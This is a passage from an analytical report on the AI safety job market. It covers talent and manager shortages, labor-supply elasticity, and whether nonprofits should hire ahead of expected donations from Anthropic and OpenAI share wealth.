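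Training programs are just as selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although the data behind this figure had not yet been published. Even so, the review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in 2026, which is a lot for such a small field. Many programs accept fewer people than they have room for. This could mean that good applicants are scarce, but the review also suggests that programs with thousands of applications may have too little time to read each one and may lose promising people more or less by chance.

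The new researchers then need supervision. According to the review, John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and found that a lack of experienced researchers makes employers hire juniors only if they can already work independently. A research manager can therefore make several other jobs possible, and does not have to be an outstanding researcher. The review describes a similar shortage of senior operations staff, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff, without whom an organization may be unable to grow. Many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, but employers consider almost none suitable. The applicants tend to be either committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the organization's aims.

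The review found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Its author had heard of organizations that struggled for a long time to find a leader, but knew of no incubator that had published figures on how many good founders apply. The author had been in the field only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient's grantmakers, so the review may reflect the needs of those two organizations more than those of others.

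Advertised posts lean heavily towards senior people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined all 69 openings that eight AI safety organizations listed in their own hiring systems on June 17, 2026. Only 6%, or about four, counted as early-career, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "junior" or the description asked for two years' experience or less. Another 46% had senior titles. Most of the rest gave no clear sign of level, so some may have been open to newcomers. Only 11 posts stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four.

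One day's openings at eight organizations can't represent the whole field, and senior posts may stay online longer because they are harder to fill. But the pattern fits the shortage of managers. A nonprofit that can't supervise more juniors has little reason to advertise for them, so the shortage of managers looks like a lack of talent to employers even while applicants see a lack of jobs.

Records of how long posts stay open would help show whether money or people limits hiring, but the best available figures come from companies rather than nonprofits. One job board collects openings in AI evaluation, training and alignment from the career pages of 94 companies. Of 500 closed posts, half disappeared within 46 days and a quarter lasted more than 110. The median for alignment and interpretability posts was 41 days. Posts usually disappear because companies have filled them, though companies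 also withdraw some. The count leaves out posts that are still open, which probably include the hardest to fill, so the true median is likely longer.

Employers may also be looking in too few places. De Santis (2026) reports that 80,000 Hours' headhunters search a database of more than 16,000 candidates to fill posts, yet about half the people eventually hired for those posts were never in it. Readers of the talent review made a related point about fieldbuilders, the people who recruit and train others. According to the review, there was almost no pool of fieldbuilders outside AI safety and effective altruism, and even junior ones need to know AI safety well. When one reader questioned the first claim, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find. Another reader still disagreed, because environmental, labor and religious movements have employed people in similar work for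 decades. The difficulty sounds more like a problem of recruitment and training than an absolute lack of people.

### How extra money divides between staff and pay

When suitable people are scarce, employers with new money can offer higher salaries. Some of the money then attracts additional people, and some goes to people who would have done the work anyway. Romer (2001) makes this point about research spending in general in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*. Spending on researchers is their number times their average pay, so it can rise even if their number doesn't.

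How the money divides depends on the elasticity of labor supply, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%. Let B be the payroll of the whole field, w the average pay and L the number of staff:

B = w × L

If the number of willing workers follows L = A × w^ε, where A is a constant, then B = A × w^(1 + ε). Solving for pay and then for staff shows how each changes with payroll:

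- pay grows in proportion to B^(1 ÷ (1 + ε))
- staff grows in proportion to B^(ε ÷ (1 + ε))

Measured in logarithms, a share ε ÷ (1 + ε) of payroll growth comes from more staff, and the rest comes from higher pay per person. If ε = 1, the split is even, so when payroll doubles, staff numbers and pay per person each rise by about 41% (a factor of √2).

| Elasticity ε | Extra staff if payroll rises by 10% | Extra staff if payroll doubles | Rise in pay if payroll doubles |
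|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.14 | 1% | 9% | 84% |
| 1 | 5% | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 7% | 68% | 19% |

The column for a 10% rise in funding shows how much talent and money each limit hiring. A field with an elasticity near zero is talent-constrained, and one with a very high elasticity is funding-constrained. At ε = 1 a field is both, since 10% more money brings in about 5% more people.

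The formula assumes that everyone doing the same work gets the same pay, so each new hire costs more than the advertised salary. Suppose a nonprofit pays 20 researchers $200,000 each and must offer $220,000 to attract one more. If it raises the others' pay to match, its payroll rises from $4 million to $4.62 million, so the new researcher costs $620,000. Paying only the new researcher the higher salary would save $400,000 a year, but existing staff who find out may leave.

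A single employer usually faces a much higher elasticity of labor supply than the field does, because it can hire from other employers in the field. Romer stresses that these moves cancel out and that, if the total number of researchers is fixed, employers can't all add researchers at once. A grant that lets one nonprofit double its staff may therefore add far fewer people to AI safety as a whole than to that nonprofit.

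### What research funding did to scientists' pay

The classic evidence comes from US government research spending. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, with changes in federal research spending. Most research spending goes on salaries, and new scientists take years to train, so Goolsbee expected pay to rise when the government spent more. Pay did rise, especially in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works might be 30% to 50% too high because they ignore the rise in pay.

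According to Romer, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP between 1980 and 1984, during a defense build-up, and Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If federal money had paid all their salaries, the formula would give elasticities of roughly 0.7 for the physicists and 1.1 for the engineers. But private employers also paid many of them, so these figures are only rough guides.

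Differences between occupations make the link to defense spending more convincing. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), which says the study covered 1968 to 1994, reports that pay also rose for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, had no such gains. A general rise in demand for engineers would probably have helped them too. The article overstates the main result by saying that most of the money went into higher salaries, whereas Goolsbee's own summary says "a significant fraction".

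Newer estimates suggest that the supply of researchers responds even less. In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) linked US patents from 1970–2019 to the stock market value of the inventions. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by 0.14%. The response fell from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterwards. If the elasticity were also 0.14 in AI safety, doubling the field's payroll would add only 9% to its staff. But inventors may receive little of a patent's value, so they could respond considerably more strongly to actual pay.

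A large increase in medical research funding had a milder effect on costs. The US National Institutes of Health budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion between 1998 and 2003. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) put the real increase at 76% using consumer prices and 66% using an index of biomedical research costs. Research costs therefore rose only about 6% more than consumer prices, and most of the added money seems to have bought more staff and materials.

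The new staff were mostly junior. The number of postdocs rose quickly, and many of the new ones came from abroad, while the number of senior scientists running their own projects barely changed. Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that scientific output increased as a result. *Be Careful What You Wish For* draws the same lesson from this episode and explains that gradual increases raise costs less because people need time to enter a field.

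The supply of labor is probably more elastic in AI safety than it was for the physicists Goolsbee studied, at least for junior staff. The field is small compared with the software industry it recruits from, and a fellowship can retrain someone in months, whereas a physicist needs a doctorate. Thousands of people already apply for posts and fellowships at current pay, so employers could hire many of them without raising salaries if they lowered their standards a little.

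Experienced research managers are closer to Goolsbee's case. The field has few of them, and more money this year can't increase the number of people with ten years' experience. Some policy jobs also have requirements that higher pay can't easily overcome, such as citizenship, a security clearance or living in Washington or Brussels. New money is therefore likely to raise senior pay and the number of junior staff, who will then need more senior supervision. But Goolsbee studied a national profession paid largely by one government, so a nonprofit can't use his figures to predict what it will have to pay its next manager.

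### Competing with AI companies for staff

AI companies recruit many of the same people as nonprofits and often pay more. On the job board that follows 94 companies, about a third of 623 open posts gave a salary range, and the median range was $210,000 to $325,000. Nonprofit salaries vary a great deal. The highest base salary Kairos advertised in 2026 was $270,000, around the middle of that range, while Epoch AI offered its talent scout $130,000. De Santis lists posts at 80,000 Hours in London from £78,000 for a junior production job to £130,000 for the head of its candidate database. The company and nonprofit jobs differ in kind and location, so the pay gap overstates what any one person would gain by moving. But companies can also offer shares, which nonprofits don't have.

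When companies raise their pay, fewer people are willing to work for nonprofits at any given salary, which lowers A in the formula. Suppose A falls by a fifth while nonprofits' total payroll stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, nonprofits' average pay would rise by about 12% and their staff would fall by about 11%. Part of any new grant money may therefore go toward keeping existing staff. This is still useful, because an organization that loses an experienced manager can also lose the work of several juniors.

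Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to pay higher salaries, which helps them compete for the best people but raises costs for everyone else. Similarly, Goolsbee found that firms without government contracts had to pay their scientists more because the government had pushed up wages. A small safety group whose grant has not grown may have to match the salaries at a group with a new $50 million grant, and so employ fewer people even though donors are giving the field more than ever.

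Established AI companies could also hire researchers partly to keep them from competitors. In a model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, large firms pay researchers above the market rate to make it harder for new rivals to hire. AI companies have little reason to treat safety nonprofits as rivals in this sense, but the nonprofits would face the higher wages anyway.

Some new money also goes to computing power. Romer notes that extra funding can buy more equipment even when the number of scientists is fixed, though US universities spent only 5% to 7% of their research budgets on equipment in the 1990s. Nonprofits that run experiments on large AI models can need to spend a much larger share on computing power.

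Suppose a nonprofit spends $8 million a year on staff and $2 million on computing. Its budget doubles to $20 million, and it raises computing to $8 million, which leaves $12 million for staff, a 50% increase. If other nonprofits are expanding at the same rate and the elasticity is 1, both its staff and its average pay will rise by about 22%. The nonprofit may still do twice as much research, because each researcher can now run larger experiments, but it would add only about one new post for every five existing ones.

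## How shares in AI companies become nonprofit budgets

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and OpenAI may follow. People and institutions that intend to give away much of their wealth own a large part of both companies. Their shares could pay for far more AI safety work than donors support now, but each kind of owner faces different obstacles to turning shares into cash for nonprofits.

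| Source of money | Who chooses the charities | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | Each co-founder | The co-founder keeps a voluntary promise |
| Anthropic employees' shares | Each employee, often with an adviser | The limits on selling and giving most shares end |
| Anthropic's matching program | The employee who makes the original gift | An employee donates shares |
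| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Stockholders approve the fund and Anthropic decides how to run it |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's board and staff | The foundation approves grants and finds the cash for them |
| Tuna and Moskovitz's Anthropic stake | Not public | The nonprofit that now holds the stake sells shares |

### The co-founders' pledge

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all seven co-founders would donate 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the pledge at $112 billion, based on Anthropic's IPO price.

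The offer price was $83. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares began trading at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on November 20, and about 13.4 billion of them exist. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The $1.5 trillion in most headlines matches the opening price, which lasted only briefly. The pledge would have been worth about $150 billion at the opening price, and it was worth about $119 billion at the close.

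The pledge's value also roughly tripled in eight months without anyone promising more, and it could shrink as fast. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

The pledge isn't legally binding. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, compares it with the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to donate most of their fortunes, which critics note most signers have yet to fulfill. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. An expectation that the money will come eventually is little help to a nonprofit setting next year's budget, and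 the promise to give 80% doesn't specify which causes will benefit.

### From an employee's share to a salary

Employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares that vest, or become the employee's property after a period of work. While a company is private, staff usually need its permission to sell. Anthropic gave permission in February 2026 through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer reports that would-be buyers had trouble finding employees willing to sell. By November 20 the company was worth about three times its February valuation, so employees who waited gained, but waiting also delayed any donations they meant to make from the proceeds.

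The listing gave the shares a public market, but Anthropic's insiders are subject to a lock-up, a period afterward during which they may not sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes an exception for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. Together they could sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings.

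If 316 million is that 10%, the group holds about 3.2 billion shares and rights to shares. At the November 20 price, they would be worth around $280 billion, nearly twice the co-founders' combined stake. That figure overstates what employees could give away, because it probably includes unvested shares and options that cost money to exercise. Still, employees as a group may matter more to charities than the seven founders, even if they give away a smaller fraction of their wealth.

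The lock-up ends in stages, according to MarketWatch. Holders of all kinds can sell about 1.3 billion more shares over four dates between December 15 and February 2, another 1.7 billion two trading days after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, and the rest over the next year. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the lock-up delays donations as well as sales.

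Employees can give more by donating shares than by selling them and donating the cash. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers* estimates that a Californian saves about 37% in capital gains tax this way. Someone with $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing could sell them, pay the tax and give about $630,000, or donate the shares and give $1 million. Most charities can't easily handle shares in a private company, so many employees give through a donor-advised fund (DAF), which can accept the shares and sell them later. Anthropic has partnered with DAF providers such as Daffy.

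Money in a DAF can't go back to the donor, which makes it more reliable than a pledge. But US law sets no minimum annual payout for a DAF, and donors can take as long as they like to choose a charity. A large sum may therefore already be legally committed to charity without any charity knowing how much it will get. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator, estimates that employees had put $20 billion to $40 billion of Anthropic equity into DAFs before the listing. That range is only a rough guide, but even the low end is about 12 times the roughly $1.6 billion that the six funders in the opening table expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

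The donor then has to choose which projects to fund. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* describes someone asking a WhatsApp group for recommendations to pass on to employees. Everyone in the group, including the essay's author, sent in a favorite project, and many of the projects didn't fit the request. The essay advises charities not to send cold emails and to make the quality of their work easy for a busy outsider to see. Well-known charities will probably find this easier than new ones.

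Many donors will want advice. Coefficient Giving invites people who plan to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds for particular causes, and Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation also advise donors on AI safety. If most employees use these advisers, the field will have many more donors but few new people deciding which groups get money. A nonprofit that Coefficient has turned down might then gain little from the new wealth, and the shortage of grantmakers' time would matter more.

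The route from a company's listing to a nonprofit's new hire could take 16 months. Suppose an employee's shares come off lock-up in March 2027 and go into a DAF in April. The employee picks an adviser by July, the adviser investigates a nonprofit's plan until October, and the money arrives in November. The nonprofit recruits for four months, and its new researcher starts in March 2028. An employee who already knows which group to support could shorten the process by half a year, while one who can't decide could add several years.

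### The matching program

Anthropic matches employees' share donations with shares of its own. According to Longterm Wiki, it originally gave three shares for each one donated, on up to half of an employee's equity, and now gives one for one, on up to a quarter. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) confirms the three-to-one ratio for early hires and reports the company's statement that about half of its employees take part in donation matching. The caps and the current ratio are less well supported because they come from Longterm Wiki, which is an aggregator.

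The change in terms makes a large difference. Take two employees who each have 10,000 shares, worth $883,000 at the November 20 price, and who each donate as many as Anthropic will match:

- Under the original terms, the employee gives 5,000 shares and Anthropic adds 15,000. Charities get 20,000 shares, worth about $1.77 million.
- Under the current terms, the employee gives 2,500 shares and Anthropic adds 2,500. Charities get 5,000 shares, worth about $440,000.

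Early hires usually also own more shares, since they joined when the company was worth far less. Most of the matching money therefore probably depends on a fairly small group of early employees. An organization trusted by a few dozen of them could raise more than one known to thousands of later hires.

Anthropic makes the match in Class N shares. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, these carry the same financial rights as the publicly traded Class A shares but generally no votes. They generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a charity should lose nothing financially by receiving them. Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost, because the match gives away part of the company. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic showed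 prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic itself has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, October 18, 2026). Approval looks likely because a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. At the November 20 price, the shares would be worth about $59 billion.

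The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If it did so once, the fund would own 7% of a company worth one and a half times as much, so its stake would more than double in value. The fund would therefore grow faster than the company during a boom.

None of this money is promised to AI safety nonprofits. Anthropic says it could go to traditional nonprofits as large donations or directly to particular groups of people. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It plans to keep its own safety research inside the company. A week later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) noted that the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided.

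The fund's legal form leaves those choices to Anthropic. The fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. Private foundations in the US generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but an LLC does not. Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, although it has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or politics. Until Anthropic names recipients or a budget, safety nonprofits have no basis for counting on anything from the fund.

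### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) valued the stake at about $220 billion in May, while Olson valued it at about $130 billion in October. Olson's figure implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion, but Fore had reported a valuation of $750 billion in January. Olson probably used an older share price.

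The foundation gives away very little of this. Its one-year goal of $1 billion across all its programs is less than half of 1% of $220 billion. A typical announcement is $60 million over three years for AI forecasts for small farmers in Asia and East Africa. *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* (2026), which tracks this money, warns that commitments can include technical support and credits as well as cash.

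The grants behind Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 belong to a program on "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. A stricter definition of AI safety would give a lower total. The published payments aren't split by cause, but the foundation had paid about $200 million to all its grantees by late September, and AI safety groups probably received much less than that.

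The OpenAI Foundation doesn't need to wait for hundreds of employees to decide, so its board could increase its giving quickly. But most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. To give away tens of billions of dollars, it would have to sell some of them, which would reduce its stake in the company it controls.

### Donors who invested early

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake into an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Pollard relays this statement but does not give the stake's value.

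This money takes the fewest steps to become salaries, because it already belongs to a nonprofit and the couple's advisers at Coefficient Giving know most AI safety groups. Once the nonprofit can sell its shares, it could fund grants within the usual few months.

Established donors can also react before anyone sells a share. If they expect others to give heavily in a few years, they have less reason to save their own money. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, saying it expected much more future funding for global health. Berger said Coefficient might grow a lot partly because it wanted "to spend faster in response to these trends". Some nonprofits may therefore already be paying salaries because of Anthropic's rise in value, even though the money comes from Facebook shares.

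### The estimate of $37 billion a year

The best-known forecast of the total came in May 2026 from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, and perhaps as much as $100 billion. The main inputs are the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the Anthropic co-founders' pledges and the matched donations of Anthropic's employees. The estimate excludes the Public Benefit Fund, which came later.

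Estimating yearly giving from a fortune also requires a guess about how fast donors will spend it. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* treats about 10% a year as a reasonable assumption because these donors may give faster than earlier ones did. At that rate, giving $37 billion a year requires about $370 billion of charitable wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion would supply about 59% of that.

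The spending rate is the weakest input. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* cites an estimate by Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, that the ultra-wealthy usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* assumes that the OpenAI Foundation would have to pay out at least 5% a year, as private foundations must. That would be $11 billion a year from the foundation alone, 11 times its current goal. A 10% rate would require $22 billion.

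Donors may give at a faster pace than Allardice's. Many AI employees believe the technology will transform the world within a few years, which gives them a reason to give soon. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that this sense of danger and promise should make them act more urgently than earlier donors. Half of Anthropic's staff take part in donation matching, which is also unusual. But the OpenAI Foundation, the largest single holder in the estimate, has so far given at a rate below even 1.2%.

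The next weakest input is the value of the shares. Asterisk notes that the total depends on two volatile companies and that the possible outcomes range much more widely than a single figure suggests. Donors may also fail to keep their word. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, wouldn't "bet the farm" on the numbers given the Giving Pledge's record, but still expects a lot of new money. The sizes of the stakes are the most certain input, because companies disclose them or outsiders can estimate them fairly well.

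### What it could mean for jobs

The following scenario is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose donors give Ransohoff's $37 billion a year and 5% of it goes to AI safety. That is $1.85 billion, slightly more than the six funders in the opening table expect to give in 2026. If a post costs $300,000 a year with benefits and overheads, the money would pay for about 6,200 posts:

posts = charitable wealth × share given each year × share for AI safety ÷ cost of a post

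The table starts from $370 billion of charitable wealth and changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Given each year | For AI safety | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: donors give 10% a year, 5% of it for safety | $37 billion | $1.85 billion | 6,200 |
| Share prices halve | $18.5 billion | $925 million | 3,100 |
| Donors give 1.2% a year | $4.4 billion | $222 million | 740 |
| 1% goes to safety | $37 billion | $370 million | 1,200 |
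| 10% goes to safety | $37 billion | $3.7 billion | 12,300 |
| Prices halve, donors give 1.2%, 1% goes to safety | $2.2 billion | $22 million | 74 |
| Prices rise by half, donors give 10%, 10% goes to safety | $55.5 billion | $5.55 billion | 18,500 |

The highest result is about 250 times the lowest, so no organization can use the estimate to decide how many people to hire. Still, it shows that the money could matter even if most of the optimism is wrong. At Allardice's 1.2%, with the other assumptions unchanged, donors could pay for 740 posts, about half of the 1,400 workers that Marcus Abramovitch estimated for the whole field. Nonprofits might not find that many suitable people, though.

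The 5% for safety is a guess. Donors close to the field give safety a much larger share. AI safety received about a third of the money Coefficient directed in 2025, and Manifund's estimate of the OpenAI Foundation's safety funding is a quarter of the foundation's one-year goal. If Anthropic's employees divided their donations as Coefficient does, 5% would be far too low. But a co-founder who gave everything to medical research would lower the average a lot, because each co-founder controls about $17 billion of the pledge at the November 20 price.

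### Other causes with a claim on the money

AI safety nonprofits' best-prepared competitors for donations are in global health, where some charities can spend large sums on proven programs. Most AI safety organizations are small. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* proposes uses such as new vaccines for diseases of poverty, and one of its posts argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year well. GiveDirectly has secured investment to supply cheap mobile phones to far more of the households it sends cash to. Many donors with ties to effective altruism also follow GiveWell's recommendations.

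The Information reported that animal welfare groups are also preparing. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and has met a couple of Anthropic employees. The field is small enough to grow several times over with only a tiny part of the money, so it may not take much from AI safety.

Political giving also competes with nonprofits for this money. By March 2026, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety regulation. Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four such candidates, by Transformer's count. US law bars donor-advised funds (DAFs) from funding election campaigns, so employees have to choose between politics and charity before they give shares to a DAF. Someone who thinks regulation matters most may therefore keep shares out of a DAF and forgo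 both the match and the tax saving.

### Money that follows the AI industry

Almost all of these sources depend on the price of AI shares. Anthropic's share price fell by about a fifth between the first trade and the close on November 20, which cut the value of the co-founders' pledge by about $30 billion. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares of the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs. More holders will be able to sell as Anthropic's lock-ups end, and MarketWatch expects the extra supply to put downward pressure on the price.

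A slump in AI would probably hit Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation together. Nonprofits would lose future grants but keep the money they had, so in that respect a slump would be less harmful than FTX's collapse. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a team at SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had legitimately earned, even if the whole industry collapsed.

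A nonprofit can find out how much a donor's promise depends on Anthropic's share price by asking whether the donor's DAF has sold its Anthropic shares. Suppose a donor promises $1 million a year for three years from a DAF that holds $3 million of Anthropic stock. If the share price halves before the first payment, the DAF can cover only half of the promise. If the DAF has already sold the stock for $3 million in cash, it can make all three payments whatever happens to Anthropic, and the nonprofit can offer a three-year contract with much less risk.

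## Whether to hire before the new money arrives

On the timetable above, an Anthropic employee's shares might not pay for a new hire at a nonprofit until March 2028. A nonprofit that starts growing now could be ready to use the money when it comes. But it could also run out of cash first and have to lay off the people it hired.

### The argument for moving early

The argument for moving early comes from Jeff Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*. Kaufman was deciding how much to donate that December and considered dipping into savings to give more than the usual 50%. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

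1. Anthropic has many employees who share effective altruism's outlook, and they may soon have a lot of money. At the $300 billion valuation then under discussion, they could add billions of dollars in funding.
2. Organizations need time to grow, as Kaufman had learned from running a biosecurity project. Once the money arrives, a lack of capacity may limit good projects more than a lack of funds.
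3. An extra dollar does more good in a year when other donors give little than in a year when they give a lot.
4. A dollar given before the wave of new money is therefore worth more than one given during it, especially if it helps an organization prepare to use later funding.

Anthropic went public about seven months before the median date on the prediction market Kaufman cited. At its opening share price of $111.50, it was worth $1.5 trillion, five times the figure Kaufman used. At the lower offer price, it was still worth more than three and a half times that figure. This supports the first premise, although most employees still can't give away the bulk of their shares.

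Kaufman illustrates the third premise with a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all this year, for totals of $1.2 million and $10 million, or split it evenly, for totals of $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9% to the charity's funding for the year if given this year, but only 1% if given next year.

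Kaufman doesn't calculate how much better the first option is. One way to do so is to assume, as Open Philanthropy did where it lacked clear data, that the good done grows with the logarithm of the money spent. With funding in millions of dollars, the two options come to:

- All now: ln 1.2 + ln 10 ≈ 2.485
- Split evenly: ln 1.1 + ln 10.1 ≈ 2.408

If the wave comes, giving now is better than splitting by 0.077, about the same as an 8% rise in one year's funding. If no wave comes and other donors give $1 million in both years, splitting is better by 0.008. If p is the chance of a wave, giving now is better on average when 0.077 × p is greater than 0.008 × (1 − p), which means p is above about 10%.

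| Other donors' gifts next year | Advantage of giving all $200,000 now |
|---|---|
| $10 million | +0.077 |
| $2 million | +0.038 |
| $1.1 million | 0 |
| $1 million | −0.008 |
| $500,000 | −0.095 |

The 10% threshold is only an illustration, and it depends heavily on what happens if the wave doesn't arrive. If other donations would instead fall by half, giving now is better only when the chance of a wave is above about 55%.

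The calculation also leaves out the cost of layoffs. Without a wave, a charity that received everything early would go from a budget of $1.2 million to $1 million and might have to dismiss people. With the split, it would have $1.1 million in both years and could keep everyone. If severance and lost work wasted $50,000 of next year's money, the threshold would rise from 10% to about 44%, and if they wasted $100,000, it would rise to about 60%.

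The calculation also leaves out Kaufman's second premise, because it treats the two years as separate. Early hires could make next year's $10 million more effective. A 5% gain would lower the threshold with $50,000 of layoff costs from 44% to about 32%. All these costs and benefits are guesses, but they show that a small chance of a windfall justifies hiring early only if layoffs would be cheap.

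Kaufman was also advising donors, who would be giving cash they already had. Like those donors, a nonprofit director who uses reserves to hire is spending money this year that could be spent next year, but the new salaries continue after the reserves are gone.

### Coefficient Giving's version

Coefficient Giving, a large funder, makes the same argument. It expects more philanthropic money but finds it "unclear how much money will materialize and when". It wants the field to be ready anyway, because organizations need "calendar time" to expand, hire and plan. It is increasing its grants in global health and farm animal welfare as well. It also thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, so it would probably want to spend quickly on AI even if no new donors appeared.

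Coefficient takes on much of the risk. Redwood Research has support for two years and Epoch AI for three, so both can hire with money an existing funder has committed. They don't need Anthropic's employees to give anything before about 2028 or 2029. If no new donors have appeared by then, Coefficient will have to renew the larger budgets itself or let the organizations shrink.

New organizations need the most time because someone has to found them before they can hire. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. Coefficient is also recruiting talent scouts, paying for successful founder referrals, and holding pitch days and workshops with other groups. Coefficient argues that AI lacks safety institutions like aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. On the timetable above, a founder who started in late 2026 would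 have about a year to build a team before a grant from an Anthropic employee arrived. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution applies the same idea on a much larger scale.

### Why the money may come late or not at all

The co-founders' pledges are voluntary, and rich people often give more slowly than they intend. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But the case for giving early doesn't depend on most of the pledges being kept. In Kaufman's example, giving now is better than waiting if other donors increase their total giving by just over 10% next year.

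That answer is more useful to someone donating across the whole field than to a single employer, because AI safety could receive far more money while a particular nonprofit gets none of it. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic's employees might want to fund different things, and a director has to worry about the same possibility when choosing whom to hire.

A fall in share prices would reduce the new money, but half of a very large sum would still be a lot for such a small field. The greater danger is that it would also hurt existing donors, as the fall in technology shares did in 2022. Nonprofits would then be closer to the situation in the bottom row of the table, where holding money in reserve is better.

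Donors may also take years to decide. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier generations because they can already see the technology's effects, though his company benefits if they do. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which connects funders with scientific projects, was more cautious and told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The shortage of grantmakers that lukeprog describes could add to the delay.

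A funding delay of a few months can ruin a nonprofit, even if it matters little to the donor. The hypothetical nonprofit described earlier has 20 staff, $5 million in the bank and yearly costs of $5 million. If it adds five people at the start of December 2026, its money lasts ten months, until the end of September 2027. Without them, it could pay everyone until the end of November. On the earlier timetable, a grant from an Anthropic employee would arrive in November, so a nonprofit that hired early could run out of money first, even if its director was right that the wave of funding was coming.

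### How Anthropic wealth differs from FTX wealth

Jenn's *The funding conversation we left unfinished* compares the excitement about Anthropic in late 2025 with the mood in 2022. Effective altruists had only begun to think about what so much money was doing to their movement when FTX collapsed. In both cases, much of the expected money depended on the value of one young company in a volatile industry. The pledges by Anthropic's co-founders are weaker in one respect than the promises of FTX's Future Fund, because the fund had named its grantees and the amounts.

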